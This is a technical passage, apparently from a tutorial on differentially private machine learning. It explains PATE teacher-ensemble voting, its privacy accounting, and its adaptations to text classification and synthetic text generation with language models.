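If the student needs 100 answers at γ = 0.05, adding up the privacy losses of the answers gives ε = 10, while the strong composition theorem gives ε = 5.80 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Papernot and colleagues reported ε = 2.04 for a run of this size because they also accounted for how strongly the teachers agreed.

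### Why agreement makes an answer cheap

If nearly all the teachers choose the same answer, that answer will almost certainly win whether or not Anna's record is in the data, so the result reveals almost nothing about her. In a close vote, one teacher can noticeably shift the chances of each answer, so the result can reveal more.

The data-dependent analysis begins by limiting q, the probability that the noise produces a different winner. If the leading answer is Δⱼ votes ahead of answer j, then

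q ≤ Σⱼ (2 + γΔⱼ) / (4e^(γΔⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the other answers. Take a task with three possible answers, 250 teachers and γ = 0.05:

- **Votes of 200, 30 and 20.** The leads are 170 and 180, and the two terms are 0.00053 and 0.00034. The bound on q is about 0.0009.
- **Votes of 90, 85 and 75.** The leads are 5 and 15, and the terms are 0.44 and 0.32. The bound is 0.76.

When the bound on q is below 1/(e^(2γ) + 1), here about 0.475, a second formula limits the log moment that the moments accountant adds up for each answer:

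α(λ) ≤ ln[ (1 − q)·((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)q))^λ + q·e^(2γλ) ].

The first term covers the expected winner, whose probability hardly depends on any one record. The second covers every other outcome, which can have a privacy loss of up to 2γ but happens only with probability q.

At λ = 8, the clear vote has a log moment of at most 0.0018. The close vote is above the cut-off, so its bound is the one that holds for any votes, 2γ²λ(λ + 1), which is 0.36. One close vote can therefore add as much to the total bound as 200 clear ones.

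For 100 answers at δ = 10⁻⁵, the total ε is 1.46 if every vote is as clear as the first example and 5.30 if every vote is as close as the second. Most of the 1.46 comes from converting the moments to (ε, δ). Because Papernot and colleagues calculated moments only up to λ = 8, the conversion adds ln(1/δ)/8, or 1.44, even if the votes reveal nothing. They reported ε = 1.44 for 500 answers about whether diabetic patients would soon return to hospital, so the teachers must have been almost unanimous, and checking higher values of λ would have given a smaller ε.

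### Getting by with few labels

Every answer can use some of the privacy budget, so the student should need as few as possible. Papernot and colleagues trained the student by semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 unlabelled images and received labels for only 100 of them. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns both to distinguish them from real images and to classify the real ones.

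The average MNIST teacher, trained on a small share of the data, was 83.9% accurate. The noisy vote of 250 teachers was 93.2% accurate, and the student reached 98.0%. A student can be more accurate than its labels because the unlabelled images show which digits look alike, so an occasional wrong label does less harm. Papernot and colleagues warn that this may work less well for data such as medical records, whose categories are not designed to look distinct.

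These conditions were also favourable because the "public" images came from the MNIST test set and so matched the private ones about as closely as possible. A hospital would rarely find public notes so similar to its own.

Papernot and colleagues tried other ways to make each answer more useful to the student. Releasing the full distribution of votes instead of the winner improved the student too little to justify the extra privacy loss. In tests without semi-supervised learning, choosing the inputs on which the student's predictions were least certain raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points for the same number of labels.

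### Gaussian noise

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They call the new rule GNMax:

argmaxⱼ { nⱼ(x) + N(0, σ²) }.

A switched vote still changes two counts by 1 each, so the list of counts moves a distance of √2. In zCDP, the measure Google uses for its keyboard models, each answer therefore costs at most ρ = 1/σ², whatever the votes are. The original data-dependent analysis relied on the (2γ, 0) guarantee, which Gaussian noise does not provide, so the 2018 version rebuilds it with Rényi DP. The bound on a changed winner becomes

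q ≤ ½ Σⱼ erfc(Δⱼ / 2σ),

where erfc, the complementary error function, measures the tail of a bell curve.

Papernot and colleagues found that Gaussian noise gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Laplace noise on a task with 150 possible answers. This is plausible because large draws are rarer with Gaussian noise, and a large draw for any of the 149 wrong answers could push it into first place. But their numerical example exaggerates the effect. For a lead of 4σ, they put q at about 10⁻⁷ with Gaussian noise and 0.018 with Laplace noise. For a single rival, their own formula gives 0.0023 with Gaussian noise, and the 2016 formula gives 0.027 with Laplace noise of scale σ.

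The later paper *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, including Papernot, 2025) reused the original vote counts of 250 teachers on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At equal privacy, Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and distributions between the two produced nearly equally accurate labels. However, both tasks have only ten possible answers, and the noise parameter never exceeded 7, whereas the 2018 MNIST run used σ = 40. The case for Gaussian noise therefore remains strongest for tasks with many possible answers.

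### Answering only when the teachers agree

Close votes cost the most privacy, and they are also the votes most likely to produce a wrong label. The Confident-GNMax rule therefore tries to leave them unanswered:

1. Take the number of votes for the leading answer and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁.
2. If the result is below a threshold T, give no answer. The student ignores this input.
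3. Otherwise, run GNMax with fresh noise of standard deviation σ₂.

The check needs its own noise because a refusal also reveals something about the votes. This noise can be large because the check only has to separate strong agreement from weak. One record changes the leading count by at most 1, so each check uses ρ = 1/(2σ₁²) of the privacy budget.

For MNIST, the settings were T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40, with 250 teachers. With these settings, a check uses about 1/28 as much of the privacy budget as an answer, but it is a rough filter. A unanimous vote passes 63% of the time, and an input whose leading answer has only 100 votes passes 25% of the time.

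In this run, the student submitted 640 images and received 286 answers. Without any credit for agreement, the privacy cost is as follows:

- The answers cost ρ = 286/40², or 0.179. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the zCDP formula converts this to ε = 3.05.
- The 640 checks add 640/(2·150²), or 0.014, to ρ. The total is then ε = 3.17.

Using the data-dependent analysis, Papernot and colleagues reported ε = 1.97 for the whole run. Compared with 2016, the student received nearly three times as many labels at a slightly lower reported ε, and its accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.5%.

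When data is uneven, teachers are most likely to disagree about rare categories and unusual cases, so the filter leaves the student with the fewest labels where it may need them most. A hospital could end up with a model that handles common complaints well but has learned little about rare diseases.

### Skipping what the student already knows

Confident-GNMax may still spend budget on inputs that the student already classifies correctly. Interactive-GNMax compares the teachers' votes with the student's own predictions. With M teachers, and a student that gives answer j the probability pⱼ, it works like this:

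1. Find the largest value of nⱼ − M·pⱼ over all answers, and add Gaussian noise.
2. If the result reaches the threshold T, run GNMax and give the student the teachers' answer.
3. If it does not, but the student is confident, use the student's own answer as the label.
4. Otherwise, give no answer.

Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 teachers identify a symbol as a comma. If the student already gives "comma" a probability of 90%, the difference for that answer is zero, and the teachers will probably not answer. If the student gives it only 10%, the difference is 4,000, which exceeds the threshold of 3,500 used in the experiment.

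Using the student's predictions consumes no privacy budget, because the student has learned only from public inputs and earlier noisy answers. Because step 2 comes before step 3, a student's confident mistake will usually be corrected before it can be reinforced. The student's predictions are not useful at the start of training, so Papernot and colleagues began with Confident-GNMax and switched to the interactive rule later.

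### The image results

The 150-answer task, Glyph, consists of symbols drawn in more than 500,000 computer fonts. It is messier than the digit tasks because at least 10% of its labels are wrong and some symbols are five times as common as others. The 65 million private images were divided among 5,000 teachers. The table gives the results from both PATE papers.

| Task | Rule | Answers | Reported ε | Student accuracy | Without privacy |
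| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | |
| | Interactive-GNMax, after a confident round | 4,341 | 0.84 | 73.2% | |

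(The running text of the 2018 paper gives 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for Confident-GNMax on Glyph. The figures in the table fit the number of unanswered queries in that text and the cost calculation in the appendix.)

The MNIST result was a clear advance in 2016. Abadi and colleagues had reached 97% with DP-SGD at ε = 8, starting from a weaker model. PATE's limits are clearer on Glyph, where the best private student was still 6.7 points below the model trained without privacy. More answers from the teachers would not have closed the gap, since a model trained on 200,000 of them reached only 77%. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to Glyph's uneven categories and wrong labels. Teachers tend to disagree about outliers, including mislabelled images.

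Research on private image models has since moved to harder tests. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that the best accuracy for DP-SGD from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is 56.4% at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, compared with over 95% without privacy. High accuracy on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence of how well either method will do on harder tasks.

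PATE's voting step is also used to generate synthetic data. In *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), a generator produces table rows, the teachers vote on whether each looks real, and a student learns from the noisy results. This removes the need for public inputs. For image generators, however, the practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which DP-SGD gave significantly better results than PATE-style training.

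### Why the reported ε is itself private information

The ε values in the table depend on the teachers' votes, which depend on the private records, so publishing these values can leak data. If the training is repeatable, an attacker who knows every record except Anna's could train the teachers with and without her record, calculate ε both ways, and see which result matches the published one.

The amount of noise needed to hide ε is also hard to choose. One record can change a teacher's vote on every input, so in the worst case it could change ε greatly. When the teachers agree strongly on a dataset, the actual change is tiny, but noise matched to that change would reveal how strongly they agree.

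Papernot and colleagues solve this in 2018 with smooth sensitivity, a technique from 2007. Let LS(D′) be the most that one record can change the cost when the dataset is D′. The smooth sensitivity of the real dataset D is

SS(D) = max over d ≥ 0 of e^(−βd) · max{ LS(D′) : D′ differs from D in at most d records }.

The smooth sensitivity SS(D) takes into account datasets where the privacy loss is more sensitive to a single record, but gives them less weight the further they are from the real dataset D. One record can therefore change SS(D) by a factor of at most e^β, so noise scaled to SS(D) reveals little about its size.

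In the MNIST run, the smooth sensitivity of the privacy loss was about 0.062, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.385. The published total was the noise plus 2.52, made up of 1.18 for the checks and answers, 0.52 for releasing the noisy figure, and 0.82 for the conversion to δ = 10⁻⁵. The Laplace results from 2016 had no such noise added, so their figure of 2.04 is unsanitised.

The next table compares the sanitised values with the worst-case ε, which follows from the noise and the number of checks and answers alone.

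| Confident-GNMax run | Worst case, Rényi accounting | Worst case, numerical accountant | Data-dependent, unsanitised | Data-dependent, sanitised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 250 teachers | 3.17 | about 2.5 | 1.97 | 2.52 ± 0.39 |
| Glyph, 5,000 teachers | 10.1 | about 9 | 2.03 | 2.29 ± 0.15 |

For MNIST, a modern accountant gives about the same ε without using the votes as the sanitised data-dependent analysis does, though a tighter conversion would also lower the sanitised figure a little. For Glyph, the data-dependent ε is about a quarter of the worst-case ε. The data-dependent analysis is therefore most worthwhile when a large group of teachers agrees strongly and the student needs thousands of answers.

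Even the sanitised figures are somewhat optimistic, because Papernot and colleagues chose the thresholds and some of the noise levels by searching directly on the private data and did not count the privacy loss from that search.

### Turning a sanitised figure into a guarantee

Sanitising the data-dependent ε makes it safe to publish, but does not prove that the student meets it. Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023) point out two problems in *Generalized PTR*. A data-dependent ε describes only one dataset and its neighbours, while differential privacy requires a limit that holds for every dataset. The noise added to ε can also be negative, so the published value may be lower than the real one.

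Their remedy is to fix the budget first and then test whether the run stayed within it:

1. Choose a budget ε′ before the run.
2. Label the public inputs with GNMax, but release nothing yet.
3. Calculate a noisy upper limit on the data-dependent cost, with enough margin that it almost never falls below the true cost.
4. Release the student if this limit is at most ε′. Otherwise, release nothing.

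The whole procedure then satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε′ plus the test's own privacy loss. Redberg and colleagues tried it on MNIST with 400 teachers and 200 answers. When they chose images on which the teachers agreed, ε fell between the worst-case figure and the unsanitised data-dependent one. When they chose images on which the teachers disagreed, the method gave a smaller ε than the worst-case calculation if the vote noise was small, but a larger one with more noise.

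A team can avoid both the leak and the test by stating the worst-case ε. It should fix the maximum numbers of checks and answers in advance, so that the budget does not depend on the votes. In *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise*, Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024) derived worst-case bounds with δ = 0 for a single choice of this kind when the counts have a known maximum, as vote counts always do. They found that these bounds made the accounting tighter when data is scarce and the privacy requirement is strict.

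### How many teachers

Adding teachers can widen the vote gap without requiring more noise for the same privacy budget. Suppose all the teachers agree on the right answer and γ = 0.05. With 10 teachers, the noise puts any given wrong answer ahead 38% of the time. With 250 teachers, this happens about once in 74,000 votes.

Adding teachers also leaves each one with less data. On MNIST, 250 teachers had about 200 images each, and their average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the data. The vote still worked because the teachers made different mistakes. Even in the largest group, the average gap in votes between the two leading answers stayed above 60% of the number of teachers. If each teacher's share of the data became much smaller, the teachers would be too inaccurate to agree, and the gap would shrink.

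The best number of teachers therefore depends on how much data the task takes to learn. On Glyph, increasing the number of teachers from 100 to 5,000 improved the balance of privacy and accuracy, but each of the 5,000 still had 13,000 images. Tasks with more possible answers are likely to need more teachers. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a variant by Zhu and colleagues that uses a nearest-neighbour method instead of splitting the data, which should help where each teacher's share would be too small.

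If each teacher belongs to a hospital that cannot share its records, the number of teachers is fixed by the number of hospitals. *CANAL* (2026) uses images of skin lesions to test a related method in which the models share noisy internal features instead of votes. With a fixed amount of data and ε = 8, accuracy rose steeply up to three teachers and then levelled off, as each teacher's smaller share of the data began to offset the benefit of lower noise. In practice each extra hospital would bring its own data, so accuracy might keep rising. But three teachers would be too few for a noisy vote, since even the 2016 noise averaged 20 votes per count.

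A single hospital is usually limited by its number of patients. With 5,000 patients and ten notes per patient, each of 250 teachers would get 20 patients, or about 200 notes. Each MNIST teacher had about as many examples, but clinical notes are much harder to classify than handwritten digits.

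## Using PATE on text

In the hospital example, each teacher had only about 200 notes, which is very little for training a text classifier from scratch. But a pretrained language model can often learn a task from one or two worked examples in its prompt, so PATE needs few changes to work for text classification. Generating text is harder, and researchers have changed PATE substantially to do it. Depending on the method, the result is a student that a team can publish, a fixed set of synthetic texts, or a service that must stop after a certain number of tokens.

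### Classification with prompts as teachers

A private example in a prompt is easy to detect. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) put single examples from DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, into GPT-3 prompts. They ran a membership inference attack based on the probability the model gave to the correct label. The attack scored 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. A company that uses such a prompt to serve customers can therefore leak the example in it.

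Their method, PromptPATE, keeps those prompts secret and uses them as teachers:

1. Draw 200 private examples and put each in its own prompt. Each prompt, combined with the same unmodified language model, is one teacher.
2. Show the teachers up to 500 public texts and let them vote on a label for each.
3. Release labels with the Confident-GNMax rule, which skips texts on which the teachers disagree.
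4. Treat each labelled public text as a candidate prompt. Test the candidates on other labelled public texts and release the best one.

The student is a short prompt containing a public text and its noisy label. Anyone with access to the same model can use this prompt without limit. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, with δ = 10⁻⁶. "Matching" public texts come from the same dataset as the private ones, and "other" texts come from a different dataset.

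| Task and model | No example | Best private example, no DP | PromptPATE, matching texts | PromptPATE, other texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment), GPT-3 Babbage | 76.3 | 93.8 | 88.8 (ε = 0.178) | 87.2 (ε = 0.187) |
| AG News (topic), Babbage | 62.0 | 78.2 | 71.7 (ε = 0.248) | 67.9 (ε = 0.258) |
| TREC (question type), Babbage | 40.7 | 58.7 | 52.8 (ε = 0.281) | 50.9 (ε = 0.293) |
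| DBpedia (topic), Babbage | 44.2 | 85.6 | 80.3 (ε = 0.194) | 74.6 (ε = 0.203) |
| SST-2, the larger GPT-3 Curie | 82.0 | 95.2 | 92.3 (ε = 0.147) | 92.7 (ε = 0.154) |
| AG News, Babbage, four examples per teacher | 62.0 | 81.0 | 73.5 (ε = 0.145) | 69.6 (ε = 0.145) |

Using prompts as teachers takes less training and storage than fine-tuning a model for each teacher. Fine-tuning 200 copies of RoBERTa-base would take 200 training runs and, at about 500 MB per copy, 100 GB of storage. The 200 prompts need no training and share one model, and labelling 500 texts with them takes 100,000 short queries. The method also works through a commercial API, but the API's provider then receives the private examples, and the DP guarantee covers only the released prompt.

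The very small values of ε depend on how strongly the teachers agreed, so they have the weaknesses of data-dependent figures described in the previous section. If the privacy analysis ignored this agreement, 100 labels at ε = 0.178 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 300 to the votes, which would hide the result of a vote among 200 teachers. Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers agree so often because they all use the same underlying model.

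PromptPATE seems to transfer little private information. With one example per teacher, it uses 200 private examples, however large the dataset is. This is enough to show a model what a sentiment label looks like, but a hospital that wants to assign hundreds of diagnostic codes would probably need its teachers to learn much more.

### Why generating text costs more

A classifier's student may need a few hundred labels, but a text of 100 tokens needs 100 votes, one for each token. With the noise from the 2018 MNIST run (σ = 40), 286 labels give a privacy loss of ρ = 0.18, before any reduction for agreement among the teachers. A hundred texts of 100 tokens would give ρ = 6.25, or an ε of about 23 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

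The large vocabulary adds to the problem. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and the voting rule adds noise to each token's vote count. Nearly all the tokens have no votes, but the largest of so many noise values is usually more than four standard deviations above zero, and a sensible token is chosen only if its noisy count is higher than that.

Teachers also often split their votes because several next words are reasonable, such as "rest", "return" and "avoid" after "The patient was advised to". Suppose 250 teachers divide evenly among the reasonable tokens. If σ is one-sixth of the votes for each of these tokens, a token with no votes wins less than 5% of the time. The worst-case privacy loss is then as follows, again with δ = 10⁻⁵.

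| Good next tokens | Votes for each | σ | ρ per token | ε for one 100-token text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 | 42 | 0.0006 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 125 | 21 | 0.0023 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 8.3 | 0.014 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.36 | 77 |

With five times as many good tokens, the privacy loss ρ is 25 times as large. The data-dependent analysis can't reduce this loss because the vote gap between equally good tokens is close to zero.

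### SeqPATE

Tian, Zhao and colleagues adapted PATE to sentence completion in *SeqPATE* (2022). They assume that the beginnings of sentences are public and the full sentences are private. In a support chat, for example, the company's questions might be public and the customers' replies private. The result is a trained student, a version of GPT-2 that a team can release. The procedure is:

1. Divide the private sentences among 2,000 teachers and fine-tune GPT-2 on each share.
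2. Let the public GPT-2 complete the public beginnings. "Cats sit" might become "Cats sit on the mats". Fine-tune the student on these pseudo-sentences.
3. Go through each pseudo-sentence word by word. If the student already ranks the next word highly, train it on that word and don't ask the teachers.
4. Otherwise, keep only the student's most likely next words, enough to cover 95% of its probability, and discard the rest of the vocabulary.
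5. Average the teachers' probabilities for the next word, add Gaussian noise, and rescale the result over the remaining words.
6. Train the student to match this noisy distribution as well as the word in the pseudo-sentence.

Because the pseudo-sentences are fixed, the teachers never have to generate text together. Each can process the sentences separately, which allowed Tian and colleagues to run all 2,000 teachers on one graphics card in three days. Steps 3 and 4 add no privacy loss because, as in Interactive-GNMax, they use only the student's own predictions.

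Averaging probabilities avoids the split vote, because a teacher that gives "rest" 40% and "return" 35% contributes both figures rather than a single vote. One private sentence affects only one teacher, and the Euclidean distance between two probability distributions is at most √2, reached when each puts all its weight on a different word. The sum of the teachers' distributions therefore has a sensitivity of at most √2, the same as a list of vote counts when one teacher changes its vote.

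For step 6, the loss for context c and pseudo-sentence word w is

−log p_θ(w | c) + λ · KL(p_agg ‖ p_θ),

where p_θ is the student's distribution, p_agg is the noisy average, and KL measures how far the student is from that average. Tian and colleagues set λ to 20, so the teachers' answers count for much more than the pseudo-sentences.

The experiments used AirDialog, which has a million utterances from flight-booking conversations, and Europarl, which has two million sentences from the European Parliament. All the private runs used ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per sentence. Lower perplexity and higher BLEU-4 are better.

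| GPT-2 trained with | AirDialog perplexity | AirDialog BLEU-4 | Europarl perplexity | Europarl BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private data, no DP | 3.88 | 17.16 | 23.25 | 0.86 |
| Pseudo-sentences only | 19.39 | 0.25 | 45.40 | 0.52 |
| DP-SGD with ghost clipping, plus pseudo-sentences | 11.17 | 1.54 | 35.77 | 0.57 |
| SeqPATE | 8.00 | 3.24 | 33.92 | 0.61 |

On AirDialog, SeqPATE's BLEU-4 score is about twice that of DP-SGD but less than a fifth of the non-private model's. (Tian and colleagues report a 59% gain over DP-SGD, but the scores in their table give 110%.) On Europarl, the two private methods score similarly, and even the non-private model rarely matches the reference sentence, because a parliamentary speech can continue in many ways.

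The DP-SGD baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. It used batches of 2,048, while Li and colleagues' rule of scaling batch size with dataset size would give roughly 25,000 for a million utterances. SeqPATE's lead disappeared above ε = 10. With little noise, DP-SGD approaches ordinary fine-tuning, while a student still doesn't learn everything its teachers learned.

On AirDialog, the full method had a BLEU-4 score of 3.24, and removing parts of it one at a time lowered the score by different amounts. Replacing averaged probabilities with votes lowered it to 1.85, and training the student only on the teachers' top word lowered it to 1.81. Asking the teachers about every word lowered it only to 3.02. The score also fell when the filter in step 4 kept too few or too many words. Keeping the student's top 50 words gave 3.35, keeping 10 gave 1.95, and keeping 200 gave 2.94.

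The filter can remove useful words from specialised text. If a drug name is common in a hospital's notes but the student assigns it a low probability, step 4 removes it even if the teachers would assign it a high one.

### Protecting a phrase that occurs many times

A per-sentence guarantee weakens when one customer's name appears in many sentences. Like ordinary PATE, SeqPATE can avoid this by giving all of a customer's text to one teacher. If a phrase appears in the data of k teachers, the sensitivity is √2·k.

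Tian and colleagues treated each AirDialog user's full name as the secret phrase and divided the data by user ID. For 96.6% of users, all of the user's text went to a single teacher. With an average ε of 3 per phrase, SeqPATE reached a BLEU-4 of 2.46. DP-SGD reached 0.57 with the group privacy rule, and 1.45 when it grouped the data in each batch by user.

The value of ε varies around the average, because a name in several teachers' training data has a higher ε than a name in only one teacher's. The method also requires knowing which person each text belongs to, and even then, a secret that several people mention can appear in several teachers' data.

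### Hot PATE and coordinated votes

Unlike SeqPATE, which gives up voting, *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the votes but changes how the teachers cast them. The goal is to generate synthetic texts as varied as the private data, which a team could then use to train a student or write a prompt. "Hot" refers to temperature, the setting that controls how varied a language model's output is.

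In the ordinary approach, each teacher votes for a token drawn at random from its own distribution. With many teachers, the vote counts stay close to their averages. If 1,000 teachers all give "ibuprofen" a probability of 20% and "codeine" 10%, the counts will be close to 200 and 100, so "ibuprofen" will beat "codeine" in practically every vote. Text generated this way keeps repeating the most common option, so the synthetic notes lack the variety of the real ones.

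Averages also hide a difference that matters for privacy. If all 1,000 teachers give a drug a 1% probability, its expected count is about ten votes. A surname has the same expected count if ten teachers predict it with certainty because it appears in their training notes. The drug is safe to release, but the surname isn't.

Hot PATE makes the teachers share their random numbers. For every token j in the vocabulary, the program draws one number uⱼ from an exponential distribution. Teacher i then votes for the token with the largest value of

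pⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ / uⱼ,

where pⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability that teacher i gives to token j. Suppose one teacher gives ibuprofen, paracetamol and codeine probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the shared numbers are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the first teacher's ratios are 0.42, 1.0 and 0.22, and the second's are 0.33, 1.33 and 0.22. Both vote for paracetamol, though the first teacher prefers ibuprofen. At the next draw they may both vote for codeine.

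Each teacher still chooses every token with the same probability as it would alone, but the teachers agree more often. These two teachers would cast the same vote 36% of the time with independent draws and 82% of the time with shared ones. The drug, to which every teacher assigns a 1% probability, now gets a large share of the votes in about 1% of draws, while the surname never gets more than about ten votes.

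Sharing the random numbers doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because they don't depend on the data and one record still changes at most one vote. The usual noise and accounting therefore apply. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable voting rule, any token supported by at least 4·ln(1/δ)/ε teachers keeps a probability roughly proportional to that support. For a single token at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 55 teachers. If no token has enough support, as when the next token belongs to a patient's ID number, the rule returns nothing. The program can then draw new random numbers or use the public model for that token.

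The experiments measured agreement among teachers instead of a total ε. A token counted as releasable if at least T teachers voted for it, since a higher T allows more noise.

In one test, each of 512 teachers was Llama-3.1-8B prompted with ten instructions from Dolly, a public set of requests written for chatbots. Even when T was half the number of teachers, coordinated votes could transfer many different first tokens of a new instruction, while independent votes could transfer only one. When the text so far was "What does the word 'ch", independent votes transferred nothing once T exceeded 17% of the number of teachers.

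The other test used an invented fact that no model could have seen in training. Each of 10,000 prompts listed 100 three-digit numbers that people on "planet Z" eat, plus one private number unique to that prompt, and asked for an example. The most popular number got about 3% of the votes when voting was independent, but more than 25% in most draws when it was coordinated. Independent sampling needed a threshold of 250 or less to pass on a fifth of the total votes, while coordinated sampling did so at 2,000. Under the approximation that Cohen and colleagues use, the higher threshold reduces ε per token eightfold.

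These are large gains at individual steps of generation. The tests do not show how good a complete synthetic dataset would be at a given total ε.

### Private prediction for synthetic text

Another group of methods needs no separate vote. A program runs many prompts in parallel, each containing a private text, and combines their next-token predictions into one token. It adds that token to every prompt and repeats the process. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls this DP inference and distinguishes the methods by how they combine the predictions.

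In the version by Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, the team adds no noise to the predictions. A language model already picks tokens at random, and that randomness can supply the privacy. The steps for each batch of about 250 private texts are:

1. Put each text in a prompt that asks for something similar.
2. Take the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Shift them so that the highest equals c, and raise any score below −c to −c.
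3. Average the clipped scores over the batch.
4. Draw a token with probability proportional to exp(average score / τ), where τ is the temperature.

With s texts in a batch, each token adds ρ = ½(c/(sτ))² to the privacy loss. Amin and colleagues generated good text with s = 250, c = 10 and τ = 2, which gives ρ = 0.0002 per token. For a thousand tokens, the total is ρ = 0.2, or ε = 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

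Privacy loss does not accumulate across batches, because each private text is in only one of them. A dataset of 120,000 news articles makes 480 batches, so the method can generate 480,000 tokens at the same ε = 3.5. Earlier methods of this kind drew new private texts for every token and produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy budgets. This method produced between 2,500 and 200,000 examples for training classifiers.

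The model can predict some tokens, such as the brackets and field names in a structured record, from a public prompt alone. The program therefore makes a noisy comparison of the public and private predictions and uses the public one if they are close. Only tokens for which the predictions differ add to the privacy loss. On film records at ε = 1, this raised the number of records generated from about 94 to 893, and the share in a valid format from 80.6% to 95.5%.

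The synthetic texts were useful as examples in prompts. On AG News, 64 synthetic examples at ε = 1 gave GPT-3 an accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 84.7% for 64 real examples and 75.3% for four real ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the best private fine-tuning still produces better training data for classifiers. A fine-tuned generator can also write any amount of text after training without weakening the privacy guarantee, whereas private prediction weakens it by generating more text from the same private data.

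A classifier trained on synthetic texts can be accurate even if the texts lack variety. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the synthetic collection resembled the real one. The 2024 method scored badly, partly because it groups articles only by broad label, so a batch of sports reports can mix football with tennis and produce an average of the two. The paper's results for AG News show the effect of three successive changes, with accuracy measured for a BERT classifier trained on the synthetic texts.

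| Training texts | Reported ε | MAUVE | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real articles | none | 0.87 | 93.8% |
| 2024 method | 3 | 0.14 | 70.1% |
| With a base model that has no instruction training, and two examples per prompt | 3 | 0.62 | 83.3% |
| Also grouping articles by narrower topic | 3 | 0.69 | 84.6% |
| Also using the median score instead of the average | 1.32 | 0.69 | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the simplest change, grouping articles by topic. The topics come from public Wikipedia text, so the grouping uses only ε = 0.1, to count how many private articles fall under each topic. On Yelp reviews at ε = 10, none of the changes improved on the 2024 method's accuracy of 91.5%, although the MAUVE score rose from 0.14 to 0.46.

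The median helps because removing one text barely changes it when all the scores are similar. But the resulting ε of 1.32 depends on both the private articles and the generated text, so it isn't comparable with the ε of 3 in the other rows.

*InvisibleInk* (2025) clips only the difference between the private scores and those from a public prompt. When the private text changes the prediction little, a small clipping limit should preserve nearly all of that difference, and a smaller limit reduces the privacy loss from each token. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) applies the 2024 sampling method to documents that a chatbot looks up when it answers questions. Both methods again produce synthetic texts.

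### Fitting the noise to actual disagreement

DP sets noise by the worst case, even for a token on which every model agrees. PAC privacy, a different kind of guarantee, sets it by how much the output really varies between possible training sets. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied it to a text service built on GPT-2:

1. From a pool of 2,064 records, mostly Wikipedia articles, make 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them. Train a LoRA adapter on each subset.
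2. Secretly pick one subset as the real training set.
3. For each token, let the public GPT-2 choose 200 candidates and let all 128 adapters vote among them. The adapters can share random numbers, as in Hot PATE.
4. Add noise to the real adapter's vote, scaled to the disagreement among all 128, and release the winning token.
5. Update a record of what an attacker could have worked out so far, and use it to set the noise for the next token.

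When all the adapters agree, step 4 adds no noise. They all agreed at 83% of positions when each voted for its most likely candidate.

The guarantee limits mutual information, the average amount that the output reveals about which subset is real. With a limit of b per token, T tokens reveal at most bT. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a record was in the real subset can then be right at most

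50% + √(bT/2)

of the time. For b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, that is 51.08%. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, whose work on classification supplied the method for adding up the cost, note that DP with ε = 0.04 gives the same limit on this attack.

At that setting, the service predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the public GPT-2 and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned on all the articles without privacy. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared it with PMixED, a private-prediction service that satisfies DP, giving both the same limit on membership inference, 73.1%. The PAC service kept 98% of the improvement its adapters gave without noise, however many tokens it released. PMixED kept at most 56% over 100 tokens and at most 3% over a million. PMixED might do better with a larger corpus, since its designers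 used 80 separate models and this corpus was large enough for only 32.

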